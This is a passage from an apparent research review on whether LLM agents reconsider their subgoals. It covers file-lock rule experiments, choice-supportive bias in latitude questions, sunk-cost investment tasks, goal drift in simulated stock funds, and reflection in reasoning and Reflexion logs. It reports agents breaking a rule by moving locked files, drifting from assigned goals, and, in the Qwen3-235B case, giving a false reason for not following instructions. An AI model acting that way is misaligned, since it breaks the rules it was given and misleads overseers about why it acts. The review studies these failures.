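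Qwen3-8B therefore seems to have lost count, and nothing suggests it was defending a choice. A person reading one of those passages would see an agent consider the new event and draw a conclusion, and would have to count the flips to find the mistake. An agent could make the same mistake when its client asks for charts, then a table, then charts again.

In 36 of the 75 cases where a flip locked the file, Qwen3.5-9B avoided the problem by using a turn to check the lock. For an agent with a subgoal, the equivalent would be rereading the client's message or asking what the client needs before doing more repairs.

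### Why fresh reasoning helped

Writing more text before acting wasn't enough to produce the improvement. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved moments per model and varied what came just before the agent's next command. The rates below are higher than those for whole episodes because the moments and the way of choosing commands differed.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violation rate | Qwen3.5-9B, violation rate |
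| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| As many dots as its reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| Its own reasoning about this episode | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Surprisingly, the agent still moved locked files when it had an accurate table of which files were locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files 18 times, compared with 155 without it, and issued nearly twice as many move commands. As a result, violations rose from 21 to 32, even though the rate per attempt fell.

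This complicates the earlier finding that GPT-5.6-sol handed back blocked subgoals almost every time once it had the facts about its grid. A strong model may need only the facts, while a small one may also need to write out what they imply for its next command. If so, recording only "the client now wants a table" may not be enough for every agent, and the justification should also state what the agent should do about it.

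A one-word check could also mislead. When asked whether a file was locked, Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly if the last stated value was still correct. If later flips had made that value wrong, its AUC without reasoning was 0.28, worse than guessing, because it tended to give the old value. Its own reasoning raised its AUC to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning. A scaffold that asks an agent to reply yes or no to "Does this subgoal still serve the goal?" may get an outdated answer.

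### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the agent's actions follow its written reasoning. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. The agent wrote its reasoning for each history, and they then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning in each history, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly. The grid agent in Okcu and colleagues' experiments also followed transplanted reasoning rather than what it could see. In the file experiments, too, the agent's context included the true state of the lock.

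The result held for Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had flipped once, so the agent had to work out the lock's current state. Of 122 such pairs, the agent moved the unlocked file in 37 and the locked file in 4. With swapped reasoning, the numbers were 4 and 39. By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning reduced moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, but the model hardly moved the unlocked file any more often, 12 times compared with 13, and swapping the reasoning changed little. It seems to have become more careful after a flip but no better at recognizing when a flip had made a move safe.

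They also tried a smaller change, leaving the agent's reasoning in place and reversing only the explicit statements about the lock, so that "locked" became "unlocked" or the reverse. This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair, so once the agent had written its plan, reversing the stated fact behind it had almost no effect. One edited passage from Qwen3.5-9B listed a file as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left it alone.

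Fresh reasoning from Qwen3-8B passes both tests from the opening section at least some of the time, since the agent's action depends on both what has changed and the text. The swaps also show that the agent takes the new fact into account while it writes, then follows the finished text with little regard for the record. A supervisor who spots a false premise in a re-justification should therefore have the agent write a new re-justification, because editing the sentence probably won't be enough.

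### From a file's lock to a subgoal's purpose

These results are probably the best evidence that an agent can reconsider by reasoning afresh, but they come from two small models by one developer. Fresh reasoning reduced violations in every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but a much larger model might not need to write anything to keep track of three flips. Even strong models can fail to update after reasoning, at least occasionally. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes "stale binding," in which a model gives an old value of the right fact, such as "gluten-free" after the user has switched to a Mediterranean diet. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both gave wrong answers about the current state after completing their reasoning, although they answered every matching question correctly when they saw only the current state.

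A lock is also easier to reconsider than a purpose. It is either open or closed, the rule determines what the agent should do in either case, and each announcement names the file concerned. By contrast, a client may mention in the middle of a long email that the meeting is now a phone call. The agent has to realize that nobody will see slides, so the chart script is no longer needed. The file experiment doesn't test whether fresh reasoning helps an agent notice a change whose relevance isn't stated.

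The file agent also had little to defend. Moving a file took one command, leaving it alone did little harm, and the agent's old notes were short statements of fact. An agent halfway through a repair has a plan, a record of effort and perhaps a dozen paragraphs about why the repair matters. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests agents that have a plan, in simulated environments that change while they work. One of the main failures was that agents kept to the plan they had made before the change, calling the same tools with similar arguments without checking what had happened. In one case, the agent kept retrying a route after it was blocked.

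That looks like attachment to a plan, but an agent that never noticed the route was blocked would make the same calls. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing agents that chose the route with agents that inherited it, while giving both the same evidence that it was blocked.

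## Whether models stay with a course because they chose it

If an agent that chose a course sticks with it longer than one that inherited it, even though both got the same bad news, its own choice is probably biasing its judgment. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, or greater confidence in an option merely because one has already chosen it. An agent with this bias would lean towards its current subgoal every time it justified it again, whatever the facts.

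### Seeing one's own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models the same question twice. The first prompt asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The second prompt repeated this exchange and added advice from a made-up adviser, described as another language model, whose answers and stated accuracy (50% to 100%) the researchers chose. The adviser agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer hidden. The model could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other half it was replaced by "xx".

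A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except the text in its context, so researchers can easily make it forget a choice and then ask again, which they can't do with a person.

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it kept that answer in all 12,000 trials. Part of the difference between the two rates is noise, because a model that answers afresh will sometimes give the other letter by chance. The published averages imply that this happened in about 12% of the trials with no advice and a hidden first answer. The model's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two letters, is better evidence of bias. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale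 from 0 to 1, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why models keep their own answers. To test whether the model was simply copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. A model that was copying would have kept the planted answers, but it changed 74.5% of them, compared with 8.8% of its own. To test whether models trust text in the context over what they remember from training, the researchers invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt. Models still changed their minds less often when their earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

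The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with one's own choices. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so Gemma may have discounted the answer for that reason. But a rational judge would have given the other model's answer more weight than its own earlier one, because another model's answer is at least weak evidence about the latitude and its own earlier answer is none.

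An agent's context normally marks which earlier messages the agent wrote. Many turns in a long task also resemble the trials without advice, because the scaffold prompts the agent to check whether its subgoal still makes sense when it has no new information. Gemma got about a quarter of these latitude questions wrong the first time, and when it could see its answer and had no advice, it kept every wrong answer.

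### Giving in too easily

The same model overreacted when the adviser disagreed. Suppose it is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a. Bayes' rule gives

new confidence in b = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the model should become less sure but stay with b. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, that would take it from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch to a. Agreement from the adviser moved its confidence by about 1.1 times the right amount, so the overreaction was almost entirely to contradiction.

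On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should change nothing. But Gemma switched more often than not when this adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential, although deference alone would also make a model overvalue agreement.

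The two errors partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials with its first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Its final confidence averaged 0.30 below the Bayesian ideal in the hidden trials and 0.09 above it in the visible ones. Overestimates and underestimates offset each other in these averages, so the model may have been off by more than 0.09 in individual visible trials. Hiding an agent's earlier decision, a seemingly obvious remedy, removed one bias here but exposed the other.

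| Model | Fewer changes of mind when the answer was visible, all advice (percentage points) | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o's bias depended heavily on whether an adviser contradicted it. Without advice, it changed its mind in 0.7% of trials when it could see its answer and 35.2% when it couldn't. When an adviser contradicted it, it gave in almost every time, whether or not it could see its earlier answer. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the largest gap of the four models, so reasoning before answering doesn't seem to remove the bias. But Kumaran and colleagues could afford only 150 questions per condition for that model. All four models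 date from 2024 or early 2025, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models that now run most agents.

### Money already spent

The latitude models never found out how their first choice had turned out, but agents often do. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, studied this with an investment task long used to measure escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course because of what one has already put in. OpenAI's o4-mini played a finance executive. In one version, it chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research. The prompt then warned it that management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. Five fictional years later, it had to split another $20 million between the same two divisions. In the other version, the model had just joined the company and a predecessor had made the first choice.

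The chosen division had since done well in half of the runs and badly in the other half. The table shows how much of the $20 million o4-mini gave to that division, averaged over 500 runs in each case.

| Who made the first investment | Division did well | Division did badly | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million | $9.76 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million | $9.01 million |

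This table compares choosing a course with inheriting one, and its last column gives a version of update sensitivity in dollars. o4-mini responded to results slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. People in the original experiment gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, whereas o4-mini gave the least in that case.

Responsibility may have nothing to do with why the newcomer gave the failing division an extra $0.53 million. The model was warned about its job only in the version where it made the first choice, and that warning could have made it more careful. An experiment that gave both executives the same warning would test this.

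Barkett and colleagues then wrote a prompt meant to produce escalation. The model played a vice president who had championed one division for more than twenty years while it declined and its rival grew. His stock options depended on the division, he feared for his job, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. o4-mini gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of 2,000 runs.

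This study compared the model's allocation with an even split and had no control group, so we don't know what the model would have done with the same two divisions without the personal history, or which of the many pressures mattered. Favouring the old division may even be sensible for a man whose savings are tied to it. The model also hadn't chosen anything earlier, since the twenty years of support existed only in the prompt. I read the result as evidence that o4-mini can play a stubborn executive when a prompt describes one. A system prompt that casts an agent as the long-time champion of a project might have a similar but milder effect.

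In another study, Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model discuss the investment. They report escalation in 99.2% of runs when the copies were equals and 46.2% when one of them was in charge. The average share for the consumer division is 0.992 in one group and 0.462 in the other, and the groups are almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.487. Someone needs to rerun this analysis before anyone relies on it.

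### A cost in the prompt and a choice in the context

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model read about a project and decided whether to continue it, with or without a sentence in the prompt about money already spent. Bose ran 12 conditions of 160 trials each, varying the scenario, the personality that the prompt gave the model, and whether the prompt named the experiment. The sentence about money changed the share of trials in which the model continued by less than 0.02 in three conditions and made no difference in the other nine. In people, the difference is about 0.35.

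The prompts also said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If the model stopped nearly every time, the test could show little about whether the sentence about past spending affected its choice. A better test would use a project whose prospects were about as good as the alternative's.

Models may also recognize the sunk-cost scenario. In the same paper, naming a famous conformity experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's rate of following an obviously wrong majority from 0% to 83.3%, so the model sometimes reproduces a result it knows about. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect, perhaps because most writing about sunk costs presents being swayed by them as a mistake. This could also explain why o4-mini withdrew from the failing division, since its prompt kept the old business-school scenario, including the investments in 1967 and 1972, which the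 model may have recognized.

The difference between a cost that the prompt mentions and an answer that the model itself gave only partly reconciles these results with the latitude experiment. It fits Bose's null result, because gpt-oss-120B had not made the earlier investment, but it doesn't explain why o4-mini withdrew after making the first investment itself.

Two other differences probably matter more. First, o4-mini saw five years of bad results, and models in the latitude experiment also shifted a lot, often too much, when something contradicted them. Second, Gemma faced the same question again, while o4-mini faced a new one, how to split $20 million, that it couldn't answer by repeating its earlier answer.

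This suggests that the danger for an agent with a subgoal is greatest in cases like the chart script, where the repair is going well and the scaffold prompts the agent on every turn with a question it has already answered.

### Keeping what the old goal bought

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent stops pursuing a subgoal once it has served its purpose. They built a simulated stock fund for the test, which Menon and colleagues later used. The agent's goal was to minimize the emissions of the companies in the fund. Its instructions told it from the start to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, because a larger fund would help with that goal, and then to return to emissions. Nobody told the agent when the fund had reached that size, so it had to check with a tool.

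By then almost all of the fund was in profitable, high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues measured two ways of failing to switch. In drift through actions, the agent goes on buying the wrong stocks or leaves its money idle. In drift through inaction, it doesn't sell the ones it already has. The score for inaction is

drift through inaction = (share of the final fund in high-emission stocks) − (that share for an agent that pursued low emissions throughout)

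with negative values counted as zero. If an agent ends with 30% of the fund in high-emission stocks and the comparison agent ends with 5%, the score is 0.25.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions, even though the prompt told the agents to sell the old stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more old stocks it kept. An agent can evidently follow the right goal in its new decisions without undoing its old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, keeping few old stocks even after 64 steps of pursuing profit and never buying the wrong ones in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

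At the end of the hardest runs, Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following. The answers generally matched the behaviour. GPT-4o mini stated the wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini, at least, seems to have lost the goal altogether, so it had no gap between goal and behaviour to explain away.

If agents stay with a course because they chose it, they should find it harder to leave their own course than another agent's. Arike and colleagues found the opposite when they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue a run that GPT-4o mini had begun. It sometimes bought the wrong stocks, which it had never done when continuing its own runs. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, though, and GPT-4o mini's history may have been a worse guide in other ways.

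Arike and colleagues think the main cause is that agents copy the patterns in their context, though they call the evidence suggestive. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced all of the agent's responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This second test shows that a long run of nonsense can derail an agent, but it does little to explain why a working agent fails to sell, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all and so automatically scores as drifting.

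### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon and colleagues repeated the stock experiments in 2026 with newer models. Their score for a fund is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

Agents had to maximize a fund's profit for 30 steps while a stream of messages urged them to care about emissions. All of the newer models had drift scores close to zero, where a fund with 30% of its budget in the wrong stocks scores 0.3. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted in response to the messages, several of them continued the drift.

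| Test | Models that reliably followed the right goal |
| --- | --- |
| Take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Take over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after a 16-step first phase should have ended | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking |
| The same, after a 32-step first phase | GPT-5.1 |
| Continue their own run after the goal is reversed | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking; Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking in most runs |

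The last row comes closest to testing whether models stay with their own choices. Each agent pursued profit for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions. They expected that agents might be especially faithful to their own earlier messages. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking did continue to pursue profit. But more models passed this test than the takeover tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, reliably switched to the new goal when the history was its own. The tests differ in too many ways to show that agents are more likely to keep an inherited course, but they don't support the idea that agents keep a course because they chose it.

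The edit was also unannounced, so an agent that carried on may not have noticed it. With thinking turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and resolved to sell everything. It was wrong about the past, since its earlier purchases had served the goal it had at the time. But its decision to sell was right under the new prompt, and it fits the finding from the file-lock experiments that fresh reasoning helps a model act on a changed fact.

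In a second simulation, of an emergency-room queue, the newer models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift much more often. Sorting a queue has fewer possible actions than trading, and Menon and colleagues suspect that this made the right action clearer. The agent also re-sorts the queue as patients come and go, so an old decision doesn't stay in place by default the way an unsold stock does.

### Reasons that follow the first lean

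These experiments measured choices. Gemma answered with a letter, and Arike and colleagues scored trades because stated reasons can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examined the stated reasons of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They first measured how strongly each model leaned towards an answer before it reasoned. They calculated the entropy of the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete indecision. For example, an agent with two options would score about 0.29 if it leaned 95 to 5 towards continuing a repair, and 0.97 if it leaned 60 to 40. Then they let the model write its reasoning and compared the text with the initial lean.

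On commonsense questions, when a model strongly favoured one answer before reasoning, its reasoning tended to be shorter, with more explanation of that answer and less of why the others were wrong. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's initial answer. When Mistral-7B was confident in a wrong answer at the start, reasoning seldom corrected it. Its accuracy over the whole set of questions fell slightly with reasoning, from 71.1% to 69.0%. On algebra problems, where its first guesses were poor, reasoning raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

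That is roughly what rationalization would look like, but the evidence is correlational. An easy question produces both a confident first answer and a short explanation, and a model that is confidently right has little reason to argue for the alternatives. The researchers dealt with part of this problem by grouping questions by how far the model favoured a wrong answer. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they didn't steer a model to change its initial lean and observe its reasons follow.

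The result needn't conflict with the latitude experiment, in which Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias because Gemma didn't overweight advice that agreed with it. The supporting evidence there came from outside, whereas Wan, Jia and Li examined evidence that the model produced itself. A model could weigh outside opinions fairly and still write mostly reasons in favour of its first idea, and re-justification consists of reasons that the model writes itself.

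So an agent can persist because of a biased decision without its text being a rationalization. A transcript from Menon and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell biased decisions from rationalizations. Shortly after the fund's goal switched from emissions to profit, Qwen3-235B, which was managing it, correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two of its old environmental stocks "prime candidates for sale". Then it wrote that it had "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system" and kept them. Its instructions required it to keep all its money, including past investments, in the best stocks.

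The reason was false and justified doing nothing, so it looks like an excuse for a decision already made. But Qwen may have kept the stocks because it misread its instructions. One test would be to give it the sell order it claimed was missing. If it then sold, the missing order had been a real obstacle. If it kept the stocks and gave another reason, it would be choosing reasons to fit its decision.

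Menon and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the budget included previous investments. GPT-5-mini then consistently followed the profit goal, which it had struggled to do after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Its earlier failure to sell therefore probably came from real uncertainty about the task. The added sentence made little difference to most of the other models.

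## What transcripts show about reflection and replanning

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they reach it, and some scaffolds make an agent criticize its last attempt or revise its plan. Researchers have counted how often this changes anything.

### Answers that stay the same

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models to maths problems. They used another model to find every line in which a response gave an answer, and a program to check whether that answer was right. They call the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%.

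The 90% figure is not very informative by itself, because a good check should confirm a right answer. Even the 2% has to be compared with what a flawless checker would produce. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate of the eight models, got its first answer wrong in about 12% of responses, and an average of about 3.2 reflections followed the first answer. A flawless checker would correct each wrong answer in the next reflection and confirm it from then on, so only about 4% of its reflections (0.12/3.2) would be corrections. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model whose first answer was wrong 44% of the time, the same rough calculation gives about 20%, so a very low share of corrections is much more informative there.

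Frequent re-justification doesn't by itself show that an agent is rationalizing. If an agent reviews its subgoal on each of 40 turns and the client changes her mind once, it should change course once and confirm the subgoal the other 39 times.

It is more useful to ask how often a wrong answer gets corrected. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report allow an estimate:

net share corrected = (final accuracy − accuracy of the first answer) / (100% − accuracy of the first answer)

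For Qwen3-8B, this is (84.7 − 81.2)/(100 − 81.2), or about 19%. The figure is net because a model also changes some right answers to wrong ones while checking them.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
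| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |

These averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. On Math500, the easiest set, the models corrected between 29% and 67% of their wrong first answers. On two sets from the AIME, a hard American school competition, no model corrected more than 10%. So the checks seem to catch slips much better than mistakes in reasoning that the model found difficult.

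Some of the corrections on Math500 may not be real, though. People who reviewed a sample of the marked answers judged about 6% to be misidentified. If the marking model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the response would seem to contain a mistake that was later fixed. Only 5% to 16% of first answers on Math500 were wrong, so a few marking errors could make a big difference.

The models also checked their answers most on easier problems, where checking was least needed. Magistral gave an average of 9.3 answers per response on Math500 and 4.0 on the harder 2025 AIME problems.

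Kang and colleagues found that training on examples of correction didn't make two small models more likely to correct their answers. They fine-tuned the models on responses to 6,000 problems and varied the share of responses that included a corrected mistake from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. This is a reason to doubt that the invented planner errors in Li and colleagues' training data teach an agent to change course.

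In these checks, a model gets no new information between its first answer to a maths problem and its second, so it has to find its own mistake. When an agent re-justifies its subgoal just after its client has written to say that a table is enough, it does have new information, and may change course more readily.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

A model can notice that something is wrong without working out why. To tell these apart, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, nearly all from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 categories. Most of the reflection was simple monitoring, such as rechecking a result. Steps that identified the cause of a failure were rare, although the labelling, mostly by Gemini 2.5 Flash, was least reliable for rare categories.

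In one of the exceptions, DeepSeek-R1 really did reconsider its approach. It was working on a geometry problem that came with code for drawing the figure, and it noticed that the coordinates in the code gave the whole triangle an area of 81, while the problem gave part of the triangle an area of 288. It then worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again without them.

Checks made after the model had answered were much less productive. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. MiniMax-M2, a newer model, did better. Its correct responses contained more monitoring than its incorrect ones, but it still seldom looked for causes.

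Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each response off after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with examples, to identify the cause of the error, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69%.

That is a large improvement, but all 62 answers were wrong, and asking a model to explain a failure implies that it failed. The latitude experiment showed how easily models change their answers when contradicted, so the same prompt might also have led them to abandon many right answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test it on right answers, so we can't calculate an update sensitivity from their result.

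### Trying again after a critique

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a more open task, writing questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to produce four such questions per session without copying or lightly rewording existing ones from the test. In half of the sessions they had to invent the questions, and in the other half they had to find suitable trick questions elsewhere.

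Three of the eight models also judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found a fault. After each failure, the model that wrote the question explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Most of the gain came from having a second try. Retries turned about 27% of the failed questions into valid ones, not much more than the 23% that succeeded the first time, and retrying with no advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Retries succeeded less often than first attempts when the models had to invent questions (13% versus 17%), but more often when they only had to find them (44% versus 29%), so reflection may have helped where the models had something to search for.

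When a retry failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first attempt 85.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it sounds, because a few faults were so common that retries would often have repeated them by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated the chance rate at 74.7%, which leaves an excess of about 11 percentage points.

One of their transcripts shows an example of a repeated fault. OpenAI's o4-mini considered a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test, though it is part of the test, and submitted it. After the riddle failed, o4-mini justified the same choice again and resubmitted it. Both times, the model considered the rule but was wrong about the fact the rule depended on.

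The judges themselves weren't very reliable, agreeing only moderately with people who checked a fifth of the questions.

### Lessons that stop changing

Reflexion is a scaffold that lets an agent attempt a task several times. After each failure, the agent writes a lesson about what went wrong, and the scaffold puts the agent's past lessons in the context for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines the published logs of Reflexion agents that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. The agents had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, and wrote at least one lesson on 50 of the tasks.

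To find lessons that had stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues calculated

repetition rate = (lessons after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all lessons after the first)

A lesson counts as a near copy if a string-comparison program scores its similarity to an earlier lesson at 0.85 or more out of 1. If an agent wrote five lessons and two of the last four were near copies, the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or above, as it was in 16 of the 50 environments.

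The 121 frozen lessons from these environments also never mentioned the object in the agent's task. In one environment the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it was shown the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. They blame the feedback, which told the agent only that it had failed, so it had to guess why.

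A rate of exactly zero is suspicious, because even a confused agent should name the right object occasionally. Matching the logs to the wrong tasks would produce lessons just like these, so the matching is worth checking before building on the result. The paper is also unclear about whether the original agents ever finished these tasks. One table lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each of the 16 tasks but shows none of them as solved.

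Frozen memory was associated with slow progress, with a correlation of 0.808 between the repetition rate and the number of trials needed. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that succeeds after one lesson has no later lessons that could repeat it, while an agent that keeps failing accumulates earlier lessons that a new one might resemble. The tasks where memory froze may also have been harder.

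Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments, wiping the memory before each attempt, to separate the effect of the lessons from the difficulty of the tasks. The agent solved two of them, both on the first attempt. In the logs, it had seven and eight trials with memory in those two environments. The lessons probably got in the way there, like the outdated notes that led Qwen3-8B to move locked files. But the agent had only one run of up to ten attempts in each environment, and it may have used a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo from the one in the old logs.

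The agent did not solve the other 14 environments without its memory, so bad lessons can't have been the only obstacle. If the original trial counts are right, the evidence against the lessons is even weaker, because the agent had solved ten of those 14 within ten trials when it had its memory.

### Replacing the agent's diagnosis

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways to improve the lessons. In one, the agent had to quote the exact action that had failed and the environment's response, give a cause in one sentence, and write a new plan that named specific objects. With this method, the agent solved the same two environments as it did when its memory was wiped.

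In the other, a program searched the record of the attempt for repeated actions and actions that got the response "Nothing happens". The scaffold put these failures in the prompt, and the agent had to explain them instead of deciding for itself what had gone wrong. The share of lessons that mentioned the right object rose from 0% to 86%, the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three environments. In the additional one, it had been looking for a lamp in the wrong place. Once the failed action was in the prompt, it looked for another lamp and finished the task on a later attempt.

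The rise to 86% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new prompt also repeated the task, including the object's name. The fall in repetition is better evidence, though solving three environments instead of two could easily be luck.

The same method gave mixed results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the program extracted the test that the agent's code had failed. Dixit and colleagues tried it on the four problems with frozen lessons. The agent still solved two of the four, gaining one and losing another. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no lessons for them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, although every lesson now named the correct type of error.

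The rerun with GPT-4o mini shows even more clearly that repetition and false belief are separate problems. All 142 of the model's lessons named the right object, yet the average repetition rate was still 0.53, and the model solved only two of the 16 environments. It also made a mistake the older model hadn't, copying the numbered-list style of its lessons into the space meant for its commands. An agent that writes the same correct lesson ten times may not know how to act on it. An agent that keeps writing "the client needs a table, so I should stop repairing the script" would also be repeating itself, and the fault would lie in what it does next.

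Dixit and colleagues also compared Reflexion logs from four kinds of task and concluded that pass-or-fail feedback produces more frozen memory than detailed feedback. This is plausible, but the comparison can't support it because the measures differ. In ALFWorld, "frozen" means a repetition rate of at least 0.5. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, it means that the agent never got the answer right in seven attempts. The 0.059 listed as HotpotQA's repetition rate is actually the rate at which the agent corrected wrong answers, but Dixit and colleagues compare it with repetition rates of 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, an online-shopping simulation. These numbers therefore can't show whether agents correct themselves more often in one domain than another.

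### Replanning on the web

An agent can also replan during an attempt, instead of only drawing lessons for the next one. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. The agent, mainly GPT-5 nano, first wrote a list of subgoals and then worked through them with clicks and searches. After each attempt at a subgoal, a model judged whether the agent had achieved it. If the agent kept failing, it had one chance to replan.

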